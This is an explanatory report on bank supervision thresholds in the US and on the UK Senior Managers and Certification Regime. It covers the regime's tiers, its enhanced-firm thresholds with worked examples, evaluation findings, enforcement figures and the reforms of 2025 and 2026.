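Fully adjusting for GDP growth since 2019 would raise the thresholds by 41.8 per cent, according to *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. The bottom of Category IV would move from $100 billion to about $142 billion, the $250 billion line to about $355 billion and the $700 billion line to nearly $1 trillion. Five banks would leave Category III, and two, Synchrony and Flagstar, would fall below the large-bank line. The Federal Reserve has discretion over banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, but only Congress can change those two statutory thresholds.

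The case for indexing is that a bank shouldn't enter a stricter tier merely by growing in line with the economy. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst quoted in The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*, welcomed it for that reason. Indexing would not exempt a bank that grew as fast as SVB did, and a bank of SVB's final size would stay in Category IV even at the higher figures. But adjusting the 2019 figures for growth also preserves any mistake regulators made in choosing them, including the lack of a measure for uninsured deposits.

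In March the Federal Reserve also proposed changes to the surcharges for global banks. It would adjust the American scoring method for economic growth and raise the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The bank in the example above would then save about $600 million by dropping one step, instead of $3 billion, but it would have more steps to stay below.

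The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, calculates in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that the proposal would cut the average American surcharge from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent. The Forum wants a full adjustment for growth since 2012, which would cut it to 1.7 per cent. The choice of starting year is therefore worth about $6 billion in capital for a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets. Barr, the only governor to vote against the March proposals, warned that they would make banks less resilient. By December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the surcharge rule.

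## British financial firms: a regime for banks extended to the whole industry

In 2016 Britain introduced stricter rules for the people who run banks, and within four years it had extended them to almost every financial firm. Under these rules, called the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), individuals can be personally liable for what goes wrong in their part of a firm. Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how those firms treat customers, and is the only regulator of most other financial firms, such as asset managers, financial advisers and consumer lenders.

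The regime grew out of a parliamentary inquiry into banking standards, which concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame for failures around the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), critics of the previous system said that regulators had to approve too many people and so lost sight of the main decision-makers. Under that system, close to 14,800 people at banks and insurers held roles that needed approval. By 2020 there were about 7,850 such roles, and some managers held more than one.

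### Senior managers, certified staff and everyone else

Senior managers have the heaviest duties. A regulator must approve them before they start, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. A bank must also make named managers responsible for certain subjects, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing. If a botched upgrade shuts down a bank's payment system for a week, the regulator knows which manager was in charge of technology. It can discipline that manager if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the failure.

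Below them are staff who could do serious harm in their jobs, such as traders and investment advisers. The firm itself must certify every year that these people are fit for their work. Before hiring anyone for a senior manager or certified role, it must get references covering the previous six years, so that people with poor records can't move quietly from one employer to the next.

Basic conduct rules apply to all other staff except those in support jobs such as catering. Staff must act with integrity, take due care, and be open with the regulators. The regime therefore divides the people in each firm into tiers, which lets a small firm and a large bank follow the same basic design.

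### The extension beyond banks

The regime first applied to banks, building societies and credit unions, in March 2016. Insurers had a similar system for their senior people until they joined fully in December 2018. A year later, the regime was extended to almost all the firms that only the FCA regulates. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* puts the number of PRA-regulated institutions at about 1,500, and the final stage added tens of thousands of firms.

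Parliament had passed the law for this extension in May 2016, two months after the regime began at banks, so it had almost no results to go on. The government wanted one consistent system for the whole industry instead of a new regime for banks and the old one for everyone else. The FCA also had aims beyond preventing bank failures, and its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) lists reducing harm to consumers and making markets work better. A pension adviser can ruin a client without endangering any bank, and the client has as much reason to want somebody held responsible as if a bank had failed. Parliament ordered this extension, whereas American lawyers' reporting duties spread through the profession's own vote.

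The same 2016 law weakened a rule meant for banks. The original legislation would have presumed senior managers responsible for a breach in their area unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. The new law made the regulator prove that they had not. A large bank could have employed lawyers and kept detailed records to meet the original test, but a two-person advisory firm could not. One risk of applying the same rule to every firm is that it may have to be mild enough for the smallest.

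### Limited scope, core and enhanced firms

Banks and insurers have their own versions of the regime, and the FCA divides the other firms into three classes. "Core" is the default. "Limited scope" covers firms such as sole traders and businesses that arrange credit as a sideline. "Enhanced" is for the largest and most complex firms.

| Duty | Limited scope | Core | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior roles that need FCA approval | Few | More, such as chief executive | Most, including heads of finance, risk and internal audit |
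| Senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects the firm must assign to a senior manager | None | Up to six for a British firm, such as financial crime | A longer list, including oversight of risk and compliance |
| A senior manager for every part of the business | No | No | Yes |
| A map of who manages what, and handover procedures | No | No | Yes |
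| Yearly certification of staff in risky roles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conduct rules for other staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A firm just below the enhanced class still has named managers, certified staff and conduct rules, so a badly placed threshold does less damage than it would if firms below it had no duties.

A firm enters the enhanced class if it meets any one of several conditions. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) raised three of the financial thresholds from 10 July 2026:

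| Condition | Before | From 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets under management | £50 billion | £65 billion |
| Yearly revenue from regulated intermediary business, such as insurance broking | £35 million | £45 million |
| Yearly revenue from regulated consumer lending | £100 million | £130 million |

All three use a three-year average. Other conditions cover non-bank mortgage firms with at least 10,000 regulated mortgages, firms that hold very large amounts of client money or assets, and certain "significant" investment firms. A firm can also join the class by notifying the FCA.

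The enhanced class is small. According to AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and similar managers, the FCA had estimated that the £50 billion threshold would cover about 110 firms. AIMA also reports that the condition for significant investment firms relied on a definition in another part of the FCA's handbook, and that it became unclear how the condition should work after the FCA removed that definition. The FCA amended the conditions in January 2023 through the *Senior Managers and Certification Regime (Significant SYSC Firm) Instrument 2023* (2023). When a threshold relies on a definition in another rule, officials can change the threshold by accident when they revise that rule.

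### An asset manager that crosses the threshold

Suppose an asset manager's financial year ends on 31 December, and it reports its assets to the FCA every six months, 30 days after each period ends. It manages an average of £60 billion in 2025, £65 billion in 2026 and £73 billion in 2027:

three-year average = (60 + 65 + 73) ÷ 3 = £66 billion

The firm's average assets first reach £65 billion on the reporting date at the end of January 2028, which meets the condition. It then has twelve months to prepare, and becomes an enhanced firm at the start of February 2029. If its assets grew steadily, they first passed £65 billion around the middle of 2026, more than two and a half years earlier.

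The firm can use this time to appoint a head of risk, get the FCA's approval for the new roles and decide who is responsible for each part of the business. The average also keeps a brief rise in share prices from changing the firm's duties. But an asset manager that grew as fast as Silicon Valley Bank, which tripled in two years, could grow to more than twice the threshold before the extra duties began.

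Leaving the class is slow too. Suppose the firm averages £75 billion in 2028, then loses clients and averages £58 billion in both 2029 and 2030. Its three-year average is still £68.7 billion at the end of 2029. It falls to £63.7 billion at the end of 2030, so the firm stops meeting the condition at the end of January 2031 at the earliest. Its status may not end then, and if it meets a condition again before leaving, it may stay in the class without a break.

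Raising the threshold can also keep a firm out of the enhanced class. Under the FCA's rules, a firm has twelve months to prepare, and it does not become enhanced if a new threshold puts its average back below the line during that time. A manager that averaged £55 billion at the end of 2025 was due to enter the class in early 2027. If its average was still below the new threshold of £65 billion at the end of 2026, it no longer had to enter, and any money it had already spent on preparing was largely wasted.

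### What the PRA's evaluation found

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2019 and 2020. It surveyed its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and advisers, reviewed regulatory data, and sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, of which 120 replied. About 96 per cent of the firms that answered and 94 per cent of the senior managers said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70 per cent of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

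Reid objects that the survey covered less than a tenth of PRA-regulated institutions, but that would matter little if the 120 firms were typical. A bigger problem is that the PRA put its questions to the senior manager overseeing the regime at each firm and the department that ran it. These people were judging their own work. They were also answering their regulator, and the PRA itself advised caution for that reason. The PRA also had no group of similar firms outside the regime for comparison.

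Surveys of bank and building society employees by the Banking Standards Board provide some independent evidence. The share who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This is consistent with the regime having helped, but the first survey took place in the year the regime began, and the 2019 survey covered a wider group of employees.

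Other findings were less clear. Half the firms said that the industry had become more averse to risk. Parliament had wanted bankers to be more careful, but some firms attributed the change to uncertainty about how much they had to document. Such uncertainty adds paperwork without necessarily improving decisions. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents that led them to cut somebody's bonus or other variable pay, but the PRA couldn't show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

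Overall, 79 per cent of firms thought the regime suited their size and complexity, but smaller firms were less likely to agree. The evaluation left out the firms that only the FCA regulates, so it provides little evidence on whether a regime designed for banks works for firms such as financial advisers, which the last extension added.

The FCA later gathered views from the wider industry through a 2023 discussion paper. According to its 2025 paper, 89 per cent of respondents agreed that the regime had made it easier to hold individuals to account, and 57 per cent said it had made it easier for firms to discipline staff. Only 140 organisations and people responded, all by choice, so these figures are also weak evidence about the typical small firm.

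### Few penalties

Formal punishment under the regime is rare. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, which relied on a freedom of information request, reported that the regime had led to 34 FCA investigations and one successful enforcement action in that time. By 8 July 2025 the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules. Eight had led to fines on individuals, six of whom the FCA also banned. Another 22 were still open, and the FCA had decided on some further penalties that were under appeal or could be appealed. The conduct rules also cover ordinary staff, so fewer than eight senior managers may have been fined.

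The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and its 2020 report. The cases it had completed by then mostly concerned breaches of the older rules, because investigations take years.

Firms also reported few breaches themselves. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notices that a firm had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, or about one for every 490 senior roles. The PRA did not know what number to expect but thought 16 looked modest.

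Several respondents told the FCA that too few penalties would weaken the deterrent effect of enforcement. They also complained that investigations took too long and harmed the people involved, even before any finding. The FCA replied that it uses the regime mainly in everyday supervision, where officials can ask a named manager to fix a problem. The penalty figures don't capture all of the regime's effect. For example, the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior role, but firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020. Some of those candidates may have expected a refusal, though others may have taken another job.

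### Cost, and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Firms have complained mainly about the cost of administration. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation* (2025) reports that firms supported high standards and direct accountability for senior managers but thought the way regulators applied the regime caused unnecessary costs. In its response of April 2026, the Treasury aimed to cut the burden by 50 per cent. Its success will be hard to judge because the FCA was still gathering evidence that month on the regime's existing cost to firms.

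The first reforms mostly reduced paperwork. Firms can now wait up to six months before reporting changes to a manager's responsibilities, and if there are several changes in that time, they send only the latest version. They must still keep the full record, but the regulator may not know straight away who was in charge when something went wrong. The FCA also removed overlapping certificates, a change it expected to cut the number of certified roles by about 15 per cent.

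The rules for people who fill in for a senior manager have also changed. A firm used to have twelve weeks to get a replacement approved. It now has twelve weeks to apply, and the stand-in can continue until the regulator decides. Because the regulator has up to three months to decide, someone could run a major part of a firm for nearly six months without approval. The FCA reduced this risk by applying the senior managers' conduct rules to stand-ins. The government also plans to shorten the limit on decisions to two months, but according to a joint announcement by the FCA and the PRA, the FCA already decided 94.7 per cent of applications within that time, and the PRA 98 per cent.

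#### Updating the enhanced thresholds

The increase of about 30 per cent in the three financial thresholds was meant to make up for inflation. The FCA will increase them again every five years, based on consumer prices. It will round each increase up to the next £1 billion for assets, or the next £1 million for revenue, and will never lower a threshold. If prices rise by 12 per cent by July 2031, the asset threshold will go from £65 billion to £73 billion.

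Most respondents supported this, but a few wanted an increase of 50 per cent to exempt more firms. Others suggested using asset prices for the asset threshold, which would address a weakness of using consumer prices. If share prices rose by 60 per cent in those five years, a manager with £50 billion in shares would have £80 billion and could enter the enhanced class without winning any new clients. However, its clients would have more money at risk, which is a reason to supervise it more closely. The FCA chose consumer prices for all three thresholds because a single measure is simpler and more consistent.

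Some respondents wanted to replace the financial thresholds with a test of risk and complexity, as critics of the $50 billion threshold for American banks had objected to relying on size alone. Such a test would make it harder for firms to predict their class. The FCA kept the financial criteria but planned to review the thresholds in the next round of reforms, including those it had left unchanged. The PRA was also considering indexing its own thresholds, as the Federal Reserve was for large American banks.

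#### How much of the common base to keep

The higher thresholds help only firms near the top of the industry. Approvals, certification and conduct rules affect far more firms, so changing them can save much more money, but it can also weaken protection for many more customers.

The next round of reforms is mainly about these shared duties. The FCA was considering fewer approvals and a simpler replacement for certification, and in April 2026 it expected to consult later that year. ACA Global's *FCA SM&CR Reforms Go Live* reports that the Treasury intended to remove certification from the Financial Services and Markets Act, a change that would need a new law. The FCA could then adjust the replacement through its own rules, and might ask less of a small adviser than of a large asset manager.

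The case for changing the yearly checks is strongest for staff whose roles barely change, since their employers repeat much the same check each year. But 86 per cent of firms in the PRA's survey said certification was always or mostly effective in improving behaviour below senior management, and only 10 per cent thought it covered too many people. Those firms were banks and insurers, most of which had far more staff and money for compliance than a small advisory firm, so their answers support keeping yearly checks at banks more than keeping them across the industry.
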